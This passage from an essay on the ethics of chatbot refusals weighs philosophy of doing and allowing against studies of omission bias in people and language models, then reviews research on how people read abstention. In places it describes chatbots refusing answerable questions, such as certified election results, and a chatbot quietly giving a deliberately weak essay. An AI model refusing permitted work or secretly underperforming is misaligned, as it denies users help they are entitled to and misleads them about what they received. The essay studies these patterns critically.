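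Training a model to decline differs importantly from releasing sharks. The sharks would have stopped any rescuer, including people unconnected to whoever released them, while a refusal rule usually stops only answers the company itself would have supplied.

### Withdrawing help and blocking it

McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, offers a way to decide how much this difference matters by asking when ending the help that keeps someone alive counts as killing. In his view, people who withdraw their own help while it still needs further effort from them let the other person die, but they kill if the help was already working, complete and able to continue without them.

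Suppose a man is holding a rope from which a climber hangs. On this account, if he lets go, he lets the climber die, even if letting go is very wrong. If he has tied the rope securely to a tree and later comes back to untie it, he kills the climber. A stranger who cuts the rope also kills the climber, because the help was not the stranger's to withdraw.

Each chatbot answer requires new computation from the developer, so a developer whose model declines is withholding its own help. This is probably still true if a filter deletes a finished reply before it reaches the user, because the reply was not yet helping anyone.

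The answer is different when users already have what they need. Some companies let people download models and run them on their own computers. If such a company could remotely disable every answer about an election, it would be removing help that was already complete and no longer depended on the company. A government that makes a developer filter its chatbot's answers also does more than withhold help, because it blocks help the developer would have given. An operator can do either. A shop that filters the chatbot on its own website limits a service it provides, but an employer that filters a chatbot its staff pay for themselves blocks a service that someone else provides.

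In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) recounts asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a report and a magazine article about the use of AI in the war in Gaza. Copilot declined, citing blocked content, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok summarised both. El Touny regards such refusals as an exercise of power rather than a neutral safeguard, and compares them to censorship. By McMahan's test, however, Microsoft withheld its own help but did not block anyone else's, because both texts were still online.

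El Touny also asks what happens to people whose country or organisation gives them access only to Copilot. They can still read the report themselves, but whether Copilot withholds help or blocks it may matter little to them.

### A duty taken on

Withholding one's own help can still be wrong if one had a duty to give it. In the English case *R v Pittwood* (1902), a railway company's gatekeeper failed to close the gate at a level crossing, and a train hit a horse and cart, killing the driver. The court convicted the gatekeeper of manslaughter. His contract was only with the railway, but the judge held that it could give him a duty to protect people using the crossing.

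A passer-by who noticed the open gate and walked on would probably have committed no crime. Kleinig explains in *Criminal Liability for Failures to Act* that Anglo-American law punishes a failure to act only where a legal duty already exists. Even someone who could easily rescue a drowning child may therefore have no duty to do so. *Liability for Manslaughter by Omission* lists sources of such a duty, including a close family relationship, voluntarily taking on responsibility and creating a dangerous situation.

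Courts are unlikely to treat an unanswered question as manslaughter, but the reasons for these duties also apply outside criminal law. The driver in *Pittwood* may well have relied on the gate, because an open gate normally means the line is clear. Chatbot users rely on companies that advertise a source of answers. Like the driver, they may have no contract with the company they rely on, and this is often the case when an operator runs the chatbot.

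The comparison is limited because the gatekeeper had one definite task, whereas a company that offers a general question-answering service doesn't promise to answer any particular question. If offering the service created a duty to answer everything, the company would wrong its users whenever its chatbot declined to write their homework. A company that advertises its chatbot as a guide to election results is closer to the gatekeeper, as is the county election office with its chatbot for voters.

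A general service may create a more limited duty not to leave users relying on help that isn't there. If the gatekeeper had wanted to stop working on Sundays, he could have told the railway and put up a sign telling drivers to look out for trains. Similarly, a company can tell users that its chatbot does not report election results and direct them to a source that does. An open refusal like this meets the duty, but a deflection or a quietly weakened answer does not, because users may think they have received the service.

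Creating a danger can also create a duty. If a chatbot has told a user that the losing candidate won an election, its company has more reason to make sure it corrects the mistake than a company whose chatbot never discussed the election. Declining further questions about the election would be a poor precaution, because it could leave the mistake uncorrected.

### Sharing out responsibility

It is doubtful that the model itself can be responsible. According to Clarke, Fischer and Ravizza hold that a responsible agent must be able to recognise reasons, including moral ones, and sometimes act on them, and must accept that others may properly hold it responsible for what it does. A language model might meet the first requirement, at least in its behaviour, but it is unclear what would count as meeting the second. The model's lack of responsibility wouldn't excuse the people who made it, just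 as the sharks' doesn't excuse whoever released them.

Users can sometimes take on part of the responsibility. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues argue that a machine should give reasons whenever it refuses a command, and that people should be able to override some refusals. Users could override a refusal based on law or ethics if they understand which norm the machine will break and accept liability, but not a refusal of a task that is impossible or would endanger other people. For example, a passenger who needs to reach a hospital could force a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn.

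None of the reasons Slavkovik and colleagues give seems to justify the refusal in case B, since naming the winner is possible, safe, legal and ethical. The closest case is probably their cleaning robot, which leaves a spill because another robot will clean it later. A chatbot might similarly leave election results to the election office. They would let users override an efficiency-based refusal only in an emergency, which seems too strict when the answer takes one sentence.

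In case A, a user who insists on a verdict can accept responsibility for relying on it, but not for the company's decision to give the same verdict to millions of others. An override is also useless to people who don't know the chatbot has refused. In case C, someone who receives a deliberately weak essay may just think the chatbot writes badly.

Responsibility also has to be divided between the developer and the operator. An operator that instructs a chatbot to write essays for only one party is responsible for that rule. The developer shares the responsibility if it knows about the instruction and could easily forbid it.

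The division is less obvious when both companies fail to do something. Suppose a chatbot can report election results only if its developer and its operator both enable a feature. Neither does, so voters get no answer. Each company can truthfully say that acting alone would have made no difference.

Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, describes two workers in separate rooms who can prevent an explosion only by pressing their buttons at the same moment, but each keeps reading a magazine. She argues that neither worker's failure caused the explosion, because the other button would have stayed up anyway. Their joint failure to press both buttons caused it, and each worker is responsible for that failure. Otherwise, both could escape responsibility for the explosion just because both behaved badly.

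Sartorio thinks the result changes if one of the buttons is stuck. The remaining worker is then responsible for not trying to prevent the explosion, but not for the explosion itself. By this reasoning, the operator shares responsibility for the missing answers if the developer neglected the feature, but not if the feature was broken and could not have worked. This may seem too generous to an operator who behaves the same way in both situations. She can reply that the operator is just as careless when the feature is broken, and is merely lucky in what the carelessness led to.

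Sometimes nobody intends the rule or even knows about it, as when a one-sided refusal is an accident of training. In *Omissions*, a review of Clarke's later book, Nelkin and Rickless describe his answer to a similar problem. Clarke imagines promising his wife to buy milk on the way home and forgetting. He can be to blame even though he was unaware of the omission, if his lack of awareness fell below a standard that applies to him, given his abilities and situation.

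Nelkin and Rickless object that Clarke seems to base the standard partly on a person's past success. Someone with a good memory who has seldom used it would then face a very low standard and escape blame. Similarly, a company should not escape blame because it has never tested its chatbot for one-sided refusals. It makes more sense to ask what a competent company in its position could have found out. Since Anthropic has published a testing method that uses paired prompts, a large developer can hardly say it had no way to check. A small business that rents a model and adds a short system prompt has a better excuse, at least until a customer complains.

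### Rules with other reasons behind them

A company can reply that its rule has nothing to do with either side. It may decline all election questions because it fears making mistakes. El Touny mentions fears about lawsuits and reputation, and points out that American law protects websites from liability for what their users post but may not protect companies for what their models write. A company with these worries might adopt the same rule whoever had won.

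Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, defended a similar distinction against Sunstein and Vermeule. She accepted that governments have special duties, but denied that this makes failing to deter murders morally equivalent to executing people. Lee quotes her example of a mother who fails to protect her child from a violent boyfriend, who then kills the child. Because the mother has a duty to protect her child, she can't excuse her failure by calling it an omission. But how guilty she is depends on whether she should have known of the danger, knowingly ignored it, or wanted the child to die. A company that foresees that its rule will help the losing candidate may likewise be at fault, but less than the scheming operator who adopts the rule for that purpose.

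This reply convincingly answers the charge that the company takes a side intentionally, but it doesn't show that the rule is justified. Lee makes the point with a story about the last twenty Picasso paintings. Burning a painting on purpose is worse than losing one through carelessness, but that doesn't settle whether to burn one to save the other nineteen. Similarly, a company with innocent motives still has to show that its reasons for declining to answer outweigh the foreseeable harm to voters.

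The reply also fails against the charge of taking a side by rule, which doesn't depend on what anyone intended.

A reason for refusing can sound unrelated to the sides in a dispute and still depend on which side is involved. A company might stop answering questions about an election because the loser's supporters are threatening a boycott. It may not care who won, but if it would have kept answering had those supporters been less angry, its rule favors whichever side makes more trouble.

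## Whether the preference for inaction is sound or a bias

The view that declining to answer is neutral relies partly on an intuition that allowing a harm is less blameworthy than causing it. Defenders of this distinction argue for it, but they also rely on how people react to particular cases. Psychologists have studied these reactions since around 1990 and call the tendency to judge harm from inaction less severely than equal harm from action "omission bias", a name that implies the tendency is a mistake.

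### Vaccines, salad dressing and a silent witness

In 1990, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children. Participants gave the highest death rate at which they would still vaccinate. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports that most people's limits were well below 9, and that the average among these participants was about 5. A parent with that limit would reject a vaccine that killed 6 in 10,000, and so accept 4 extra deaths for every 10,000 children.

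In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave 57 students stories in which someone means to cause harm. In one, John, a tennis player, knows that his opponent, Ivan, is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's salad dressing contains it. John either recommends the dressing or says nothing when Ivan orders it himself. The students rated John's immorality in each ending from 0 to −100. They saw the endings side by side so that they would understand that his intention was the same in each.

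Baron and Ritov report that in a version of this story with 33 participants, ten thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and nobody thought he behaved worse when he kept quiet. The other 23, a majority, saw no difference.

The other story resembles case B. Ellen sees a car accident and knows that Lyle, a man from her town, caused it. To protect him, she either tells the police that the other driver was at fault or tells them nothing. When she tells them nothing, she is like the scheming operator whose chatbot declines to name the winner.

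Some critics doubted that omission bias was a general tendency. They argued that vaccination is too complex a decision to test it, that questions about numerical risks confuse people, and that the effect may disappear when participants see only one version of a story. To test the last objection, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020, *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*) showed each of 313 Americans only one ending to each of the 1991 stories. Participants still judged the harmful action more immoral than the harmful omission, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the accident story. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, someone who read about the action would judge it more harshly than someone who read about the omission about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

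*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found a similar average effect of 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger for blame than for decisions. There were some signs of publication bias, which would make the average too high.

Some of this difference may come from how people judge motive. Jamison and colleagues found that participants thought the harm was more intentional when the person acted, by 0.28 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.58 in the accident story, although the stories described the same thoughts in both cases. Readers who blame the silent Ellen less because they think she meant less harm are not treating omissions as less serious in themselves. Rachels suspected a similar confusion in how people judge killing and letting die.

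### Omission bias in language models

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four language models with 285 people from a representative US sample on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good. The models, all from around 2024, were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did.

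404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports how people and models answered questions about helping others, such as whether to quit a job you hate that helps many people. Human participants chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

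Cheung and colleagues replicated the omission bias in two further studies, with 474 and 491 people. The second used everyday dilemmas from Reddit. They also found that most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the question was reversed. 404 Media reports that the lean towards "no" on the Reddit dilemmas was 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 in the models.

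Both biases seem to come from fine-tuning a model as a chatbot. Llama 3.1 showed neither bias before any fine-tuning, but the version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both strongly. A third version, fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, also showed neither, so fine-tuning does not always produce them. This comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that a chatbot's preference for inaction may reflect what its developers and their testers rewarded.

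In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, OMIT, from 218 dilemmas with two versions each. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend could kill it to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop the friend. Answering "no" leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second, so a model that answers "no" to both prefers inaction whatever happens to the deer.

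The researchers selected the dilemmas by having a language model answer 657 candidates as a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist, who asks what nobody could reasonably reject. They kept a dilemma if at least two of these five theories consistently favoured opposite outcomes. They gave the models they then tested no theory to follow. Eight models in the main test answered "no" to both versions in an average of 30% of the selected dilemmas, compared with about 17% of a random sample of the candidates. The preference for inaction was therefore stronger where ethical theories conflict, and the figures below would probably be lower for ordinary moral questions.

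| Model | "No" to both (inaction) | "Yes" to both (action) | Same outcome preferred in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
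| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

In the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the larger model showed less omission bias. Grok 4.3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o chose action in both versions more often than inaction. GPT-4o was also one of the four models in the 2025 study, so the measured strength of the bias depends heavily on the dilemmas and the method. The thirteen models date from 2024 to 2026, but none is a current flagship from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. OMIT had no human participants, so it can't show whether these models are more biased than people.

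### Preferring inaction or preferring "no"

In OMIT, inaction is always the "no" answer, so a model that tends to answer "no" will appear to have omission bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found this tendency in an earlier generation of models, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were also highly sensitive to format changes as slight as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

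Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tried to separate these influences in ten models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. Huang independently varied the wording of the question, the order of the answers and their labels across 1.35 million trials on 20 dilemmas. With extended reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no", out of a possible 1. Some of its apparent omission bias in OMIT may therefore be a tendency to answer "no". GPT-5.6-Luna instead leaned towards the affirmative verdict, however it was labelled.

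Huang also found that the models' ratings of how acceptable each option was changed much less with the wording than their yes-or-no answers did. The decisions they wrote in their own words largely agreed with these ratings (median correlation 0.87). A model can therefore have a fairly consistent moral view that a yes-or-no question fails to reveal.

### The debunking argument

These experiments suggest an argument against the doctrine of doing and allowing. Its defenders rely on the judgment, in particular cases, that doing harm is worse than allowing it. If such judgments come from the wording of a question, or from a habit applied where it doesn't belong, people would probably make them whether or not the distinction mattered morally, so the judgments would be weak evidence that it does.

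Spranca and colleagues made an early version of this argument. Harmful omissions usually involve less malice and effort than harmful actions and more often result from ignorance, so judging them less harshly is a good rule of thumb. The researchers thought people apply this rule too broadly, like a student who learns that the area of a parallelogram is its base times its height and then uses the formula for a trapezoid. They also suspected a selfish motive, since people who hold themselves responsible only for the harm they cause needn't worry about failing to help.

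Research on people supports the part of the argument about wording. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald et al., 2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on how moral judgements change when the same outcome is described positively or negatively, such as lives saved or lives lost. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, falling to 0.22 after a correction for publication bias.

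### Why the distinction could survive

An effect of 0.22 is small, and it may occur mostly in close calls. Huang found that the form of the question changed models' answers when their preferences were weak, but hardly at all when they were strong. If people are similar, sensitivity to wording gives little reason to doubt their judgments about clear cases, such as Foot's man trapped on the road.

A more important reply is that OMIT changes more than the wording. Having a friend kill a deer is different behaviour from failing to stop the friend, and the doctrine implies that this difference can matter. Someone who believes that killing needs more justification than not interfering could answer "no" to both questions on principle, yet under OMIT this would count as bias. Spranca and colleagues openly assume that actions and omissions in their stories are morally equivalent, so they call the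 difference in people's judgements a bias. Their experiments show that many people make the distinction, but not that it is wrong to make it.

Standard moral dilemmas can also mislead, because breaking a moral rule usually requires action. *Beyond Trolleyology* discusses the case of a man on a footbridge whom you could push in front of a runaway trolley to save five people. In a modified version, the man is already falling and you could grab his arm, but then the five would die. Someone who neither pushes him nor grabs his arm may prefer inaction, but may instead believe that killing one person to save five is wrong while letting one die to save five is permissible.

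Ritov and Baron's vaccine experiment is harder to explain with the doctrine. Foot's and Quinn's defences depend on people's rights against interference, but a child has little reason to complain about a vaccine that lowers their overall risk of dying. A parent who refuses it seems to treat inaction as safer than it is.

Defenders can also say that a principle may be sound even if people apply it badly. People's estimates of probability depend on wording too, and nobody rejects probability theory for that reason. The comparison is imperfect, because mathematicians can prove results about probability without relying on intuitions, whereas philosophers usually test the doctrine against them. But the doctrine's critics rely on intuitions too. Rachels's example of the two men in the bathroom depends on readers' reactions, so it loses some of its force if reactions to cases are unreliable.

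The doctrine can therefore survive the debunking argument, but its defenders can't justify a particular refusal only by saying that declining feels less bad than answering. They need a reason that applies to that refusal and doesn't depend on feelings about omissions, such as the worry about scale in case A.

### Refusing without weighing the cost

None of these experiments measured how often models refuse. OMIT told the models not to refuse, and when ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet declined some of the dilemmas in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, the researchers prompted them again to choose. A model that advises leaving the deer alone has also answered the question rather than refused. Still, training that rewards cautious advice could plausibly reward cautious refusals too.

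Companies may also prefer refusals because refusals draw less blame. *The omission strategy* proposes that people choose omissions for the same reason. One wrong answer about an election can make the news, while thousands of unhelpful refusals seldom do, so preferring refusals may be sensible for a chatbot company without being good for its users.

The vaccine experiment suggests how this could distort a refusal rule. Parents who would accept a vaccine risk of at most 5 in 10,000 to avoid a flu risk of 10 in 10,000 were in effect counting a death from the vaccine as twice as bad as a death from flu. If a wrong answer is four times as bad as a missing one, a chatbot should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If its developer counts wrong answers as twice as bad as they are, the threshold rises to 87.5%, and the chatbot will decline questions it is 80% likely to answer correctly.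 This error matters most for questions that the chatbot can probably, but not certainly, answer correctly.

Asking a model to reason may help, depending on when it reasons. When Lee and colleagues asked the eight models in their main test to think step by step before answering, the average rate of "no" to both versions fell from 30% to 14%. But the rate of "yes" to both rose from 6% to 14%, so some of the bias only changed direction. When the models first gave a tentative answer, then argued against it and answered again, the rate of "no" to both rose to 40%. The researchers suggest that the later reasoning may have rationalised an early preference for inaction. If refusals work similarly, a model that decides to decline and then explains why may give a sensible reason without having considered what the user would lose.

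Developers can check for this by adapting OMIT's method and reversing the default. Suppose a chatbot already names the winners of certified elections, and someone proposes making it stop. Few people would see a good reason for the change, which suggests that refusing in case B seems reasonable only when refusal is already the default. If a chatbot were already telling millions of people whether abortion should be legal, many people would want it to stop, so the preference for declining in case A doesn't depend on the default.

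## What people infer when someone declines to take a position

If a refusal conveys a stance, people who receive it should be able to identify that stance. Psychologists have tested this with human speakers by describing someone who declines to take a position and asking observers what that person really thinks.

### Reading an opinion into an abstention

In *When and Why “Staying out of It” Backfires*, Silver and Shaw (2022) reported eleven experiments with 4,383 participants. In Experiment 1a, 301 people read one of three stories about a public figure. A judge was asked whether abortion should be legal, a businessman whether American football players should have to stand for the national anthem, and an elected representative whether Confederate statues should stay up. Each replied that the issue was very complex and that they could not take a side at that time. The versions of each story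 differed only in the audience's prevailing view.

Participants then guessed the speaker's private opinion on a scale from −3 (strongly liberal) to +3 (strongly conservative). Their average guess was +1.11 when the audience was liberal and −0.89 when it was conservative, so participants inferred opposite opinions from the same words. Silver and Shaw's explanation is that a speaker who agreed with the audience could truthfully say so and be more popular for it, so declining suggests disagreement.

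Short written stories probably exaggerate the effect. The two audiences' averages were 2.00 points apart in Experiment 1a. They were only 0.28 points apart when participants watched a real clip of a football team's owner avoiding the anthem question, and 0.72 points apart for a clip of a pop singer declining to discuss politics.

Abstaining also made people trust speakers less. In another experiment, 401 people read about a businessman considering a run for office. They rated his trustworthiness at 3.48 out of 7 when he wouldn't take a side on the anthem, and at 5.39 when he openly contradicted his audience. Even participants who shared the audience's view trusted him more when he contradicted it than when he abstained.

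In two experiments, people played a game for real money in which cooperating paid off only if their partner cooperated too. In one, 402 people chose between a partner who disagreed with them about guns and one who had declined to take a side, and 61.2% chose the one who disagreed. In the other, 600 different people had no choice of partner. They cooperated about as often with partners who had declined to take a side (70.5%) as with partners who disagreed with them (72.7%), and more often with partners who agreed with them (90.1%).

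### When abstaining looks strategic

Silver and Shaw argue that people distrust abstention only when it looks like a tactic. In one test, an elected judge told an interviewer that he was neutral on gun control. When he was about to seek re-election, participants suspected him of disagreeing with his audience and rated their trust in him at 3.19. When he was about to retire, they suspected no disagreement on average, and trust was higher, at 3.86.

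In the other test, a businesswoman running for office declined to take a side on border security, and participants rated their trust in her at 3.04. Participants who also read that she had privately told her husband she had always been neutral rated it at 5.02, about the same as the 5.21 she received when she openly opposed her audience. So people don't seem to object to moderate views or unanswered questions in themselves.

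The word "only" is more accurate for the businesswoman than for the judge. Trust in the retiring judge was slightly below the middle of the scale even though he had nothing to gain. Suspected disagreement also accounted for 0.17 of the 0.67-point difference in trust between the two versions of the judge, so other reasons for distrust may matter too.

Giving a reason for not taking sides increases trust somewhat. In a further experiment, a new acquaintance who declined to take sides on gun control scored 4.46 for trust with no explanation, 4.80 after saying they tried not to talk about politics with friends, 4.97 after saying they saw good arguments on both sides, and 5.04 after saying they didn't know enough. An acquaintance who openly disagreed scored highest, at 5.29, though the difference between 5.29 and 5.04 could be due to chance. Saying they didn't know enough also made the acquaintance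 seem much less competent.

### "I am neutral" and "I do not discuss this"

*Indifferent or Impartial?* (Ruttan, Adams and DeCelles, 2025) reports eleven studies in which participants generally judged people who said they were neutral about as harshly as people who disagreed with them. *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds* (Kelly, 2026) describes versions of the studies in which the neutral person was a colleague, a guest at a holiday dinner or someone posting on social media.

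One of the studies also included a colleague who opted out of a conversation about immigration. Participants rated each colleague from 1 to 7.

| The colleague | Moral | Trustworthy | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the participant | 5.74 | 5.71 | 6.02 |
| Opted out of the conversation | 5.48 | 5.44 | 5.87 |
| Disagreed with the participant | 4.57 | 4.50 | 5.24 |
| Was neutral and gave no reason | 4.44 | 4.38 | 4.58 |
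| Was neutral, seeing both sides | 4.84 | 4.80 | 4.86 |
| Was neutral, to avoid conflict | 4.83 | 4.89 | 5.12 |
| Was neutral, lacking information | 4.66 | 4.75 | 5.03 |
| Was neutral, for strategic reasons | 4.55 | 4.35 | 5.02 |
| Was neutral, not caring about the issue | 4.34 | 4.45 | 5.08 |

Participants thought about as well of the colleague who opted out as of the one who agreed. When they guessed the colleagues' private opinions, they placed the one who opted out (3.71) and the one who gave no reason for being neutral (3.60) at nearly the same point, slightly against more immigration. They seem to have suspected that both held similar opinions, but to have thought worse of the one who claimed to have none.

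Someone who says "I am neutral" on a moral question is describing their own views, and many hearers assume the description is false. "I do not discuss this" describes only the speaker's behavior, so even someone with a strong opinion can say it truthfully, as long as they don't discuss the subject.

Professed neutrality can also suggest that the speaker doesn't care, though people who refuse to discuss an issue such as immigration may care about it deeply. In the dinner study, apparent apathy accounted for part of the neutral guest's lower moral rating. Whether seeming strategic also contributed depended on the method of analysis. Consistent with the apathy explanation, another study found that neutrality about affirmative action lowered a person's moral rating, but neutrality about online courses, which few people consider a moral issue, did not.

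The two research teams disagree about how much suspected opposition matters. Ruttan and colleagues adjusted for what participants thought neutral people really believed, and found that neutral people still received lower ratings. But the adjustment used a scale from opposing the policy to supporting it, not from disagreeing with the participant to agreeing, so it may have missed some of the suspicion that Silver and Shaw measured.

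The studies also differ on refusing to discuss politics. In Silver and Shaw's experiment, refusing earned less trust than disagreeing. The acquaintance in that experiment first said they would rather not take sides "right now", so the rule about friends may have sounded like an excuse. The setting may also matter, since many people think it normal to avoid politics at work. Rotman Insights Hub's *The hidden risk of staying neutral* cautions that opting out may be appropriate only in some settings, such as the workplace.

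Some people also like neutrality more than these averages suggest. *The preference for attitude neutrality* (Vaughan-Johnston, Fowlie and colleagues, 2025) studies this preference. Co-author Laura Wallace, in Emory Business' *Expert Insight*, compares it to a value system that guides people's reactions to many issues.

### Whether the suspicion is justified

These experiments show what observers infer, but not whether the inferences are correct. In one of Ruttan and colleagues' studies, participants said how they would respond if affirmative action came up in an informal conversation at work. According to Rotman Insights Hub, 59% would say they were neutral, but only 23% privately were. At most 39% of those claiming neutrality (23 of 59) would therefore be telling the truth, so it is reasonable for an observer to doubt such a claim.

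Guessing which opinion lies behind the claim is harder. In another study by the same team, 298 people chose a message about affirmative action to send to a stranger and also gave their private views.

| | Private view | Message sent |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 61.4% | 52.3% |
| Neutral | 10.7% | 33.6% |
| Opposed | 27.9% | 14.1% |

If everyone who was privately neutral said so, and nobody claimed to support the other side, then the neutral messages came from the 10.7% of senders who were neutral, the 9.1% who hid their support for affirmative action and the 13.8% who hid their opposition. A recipient who assumed that a neutral sender opposed affirmative action would have been right only 41% of the time (13.8 ÷ 33.6). That is well above the 28% of all senders who opposed it, so a neutral message was some evidence of opposition, but most people who sent one were not opposed.

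Declining to take a position may be better evidence of disagreement when the speaker knows what the audience thinks. Silver and Shaw asked 495 people to imagine disagreeing with colleagues whose trust they needed, and 62.8% said they would try to stay out of the discussion. This study didn't measure how often people stay out when they agree with their colleagues, so we can't tell from it how much staying out reveals.

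### How users react to refusals by AI systems

The largest study of reactions to AI refusals, Pasch's *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' responses to the same prompt. Ordinary responses won 36% of the time, refusals that cited a technical limit or missing information won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Ethical refusals did better when the request was highly sensitive, for instance when it involved something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the request.

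Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse than technical ones because users feel that the system is judging them, whereas they accept a technical limit as unavoidable. This would fit Silver and Shaw's finding that ignorance is one of the least damaging reasons for not taking sides. However, the two kinds of refusal usually respond to different requests, which may explain some of the difference. A user who wanted a poem and didn't get one also has an obvious reason to prefer the other response, even if they infer nothing from the refusal.

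Other research concerns how refusals are worded. Li and colleagues summarise studies in which users found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that gave information or suggested alternatives. They also report that users viewed unexplained refusals more negatively than replies with safe, general information. But satisfaction can be a misleading guide, because users may be happiest with a refusal they don't notice. One of the five kinds of response tested in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) gives general information without saying that it leaves anything out, which the researchers describe as an "illusion of compliance".

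None of this research shows which side, if any, users think a refusal favours, and nobody seems to have asked them directly in a published experiment. Studies of chatbots that express opinions offer indirect evidence. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), participants rated models that shared their opinions as more competent, trustworthy and warm, so people can respond to a chatbot's stated opinions much as they respond to a person's.

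In a smaller experiment, reported in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people talked to a chatbot that agreed with them, opposed them or was balanced. They trusted the balanced chatbot more than the opposing one (5.49 against 4.56), whereas Silver and Shaw's participants trusted open opponents more than people who abstained. But the balanced chatbot discussed the issue instead of declining to, and two participants thought the opposing chatbot kept changing its mind.

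### What carries over to machines

Silver and Shaw's explanation requires a speaker who has an opinion and a reason to hide it, and a chatbot may have neither. It has no votes or friendships to lose, so users might treat it like the retiring judge and accept its abstention as sincere.

The company that makes the chatbot is more like the judge seeking re-election, since its managers have opinions and it has customers and governments to please. A user who thinks the model has no opinions can still suspect the company of hiding one. Such suspicion can affect how people see the technology in general. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, the strongest warning that ChatGPT was biased against participants' own party lowered their trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations. The effect was small, but the warning was only a short text about one product.

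Users would also struggle to tell which opinion the company was hiding. Silver and Shaw's participants inferred the hidden opinion from the audience's views, but a chatbot with a billion users has an audience on both sides of most disputes. When the audience is divided, the researchers expect people to suspect that the speaker is hiding an opinion without knowing which one. In case A, supporters and opponents of legal abortion might each suspect the company of being against them. Users who had already told the chatbot their own view could guess more easily, because the refusal could then look like an attempt to avoid disagreeing with them.

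Users may excuse a chatbot for not taking a position if they think its role requires neutrality. Silver and Shaw suggest that people may excuse judges, senior officials and journalists for the same reason, but they did not test this. Their first experiment gives some reason for doubt, since participants drew the strongest inferences from the judge who wouldn't discuss abortion. But many American judges have to win elections, so participants may have seen this one as a politician.

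The distinction between professing neutrality and opting out probably matters for chatbots too. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) draws a similar one. It counts a response as taking a position if the assistant says it sees merit on both sides and wouldn't pick one, and as a refusal if the assistant says it has no personal opinions and sets out the arguments. "I have no opinions" may be more believable from a machine than from a colleague, and less likely to suggest apathy. But it is still a claim about the speaker's inner state, and a user who has noticed a slant in the chatbot's other answers may not believe it.

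Case B concerns a fact, whereas participants in all of these experiments guessed what speakers thought about disputed policies and politics. Silver and Shaw mention a politician who has to say whether an election was fraudulent, but none of their experiments used that example. Their results make it plausible that users would suspect the chatbot's company of favouring the loser, but don't show that users would start to doubt the election result.

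### What users are entitled to infer

A pattern of refusals can justify conclusions about whoever set the rules behind it. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian chatbots, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often when users asked about political figures in Russian. The researchers saw signs of a strategy to avoid mainly domestic figures or their allies. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* found that refusals by Chinese-developed models reflected Chinese censorship's known priorities of domestic politics and collective action, such as protests, although the models also resisted requests involving political criticism.

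A single refusal justifies much less. Some of the refusals in the Russian study came from models that said they didn't know the politician. Even a refusal on a political subject may have an innocent reason, and *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) acknowledges that censorship is inherently difficult to distinguish from other refusals.

A refusal to discuss a subject doesn't by itself show what is true about it. If a government makes chatbots refuse questions about a massacre, users can reasonably conclude that the government finds the subject embarrassing, and perhaps that it has something to hide. But a company may make its chatbot refuse questions about an election only because it fears complaints.

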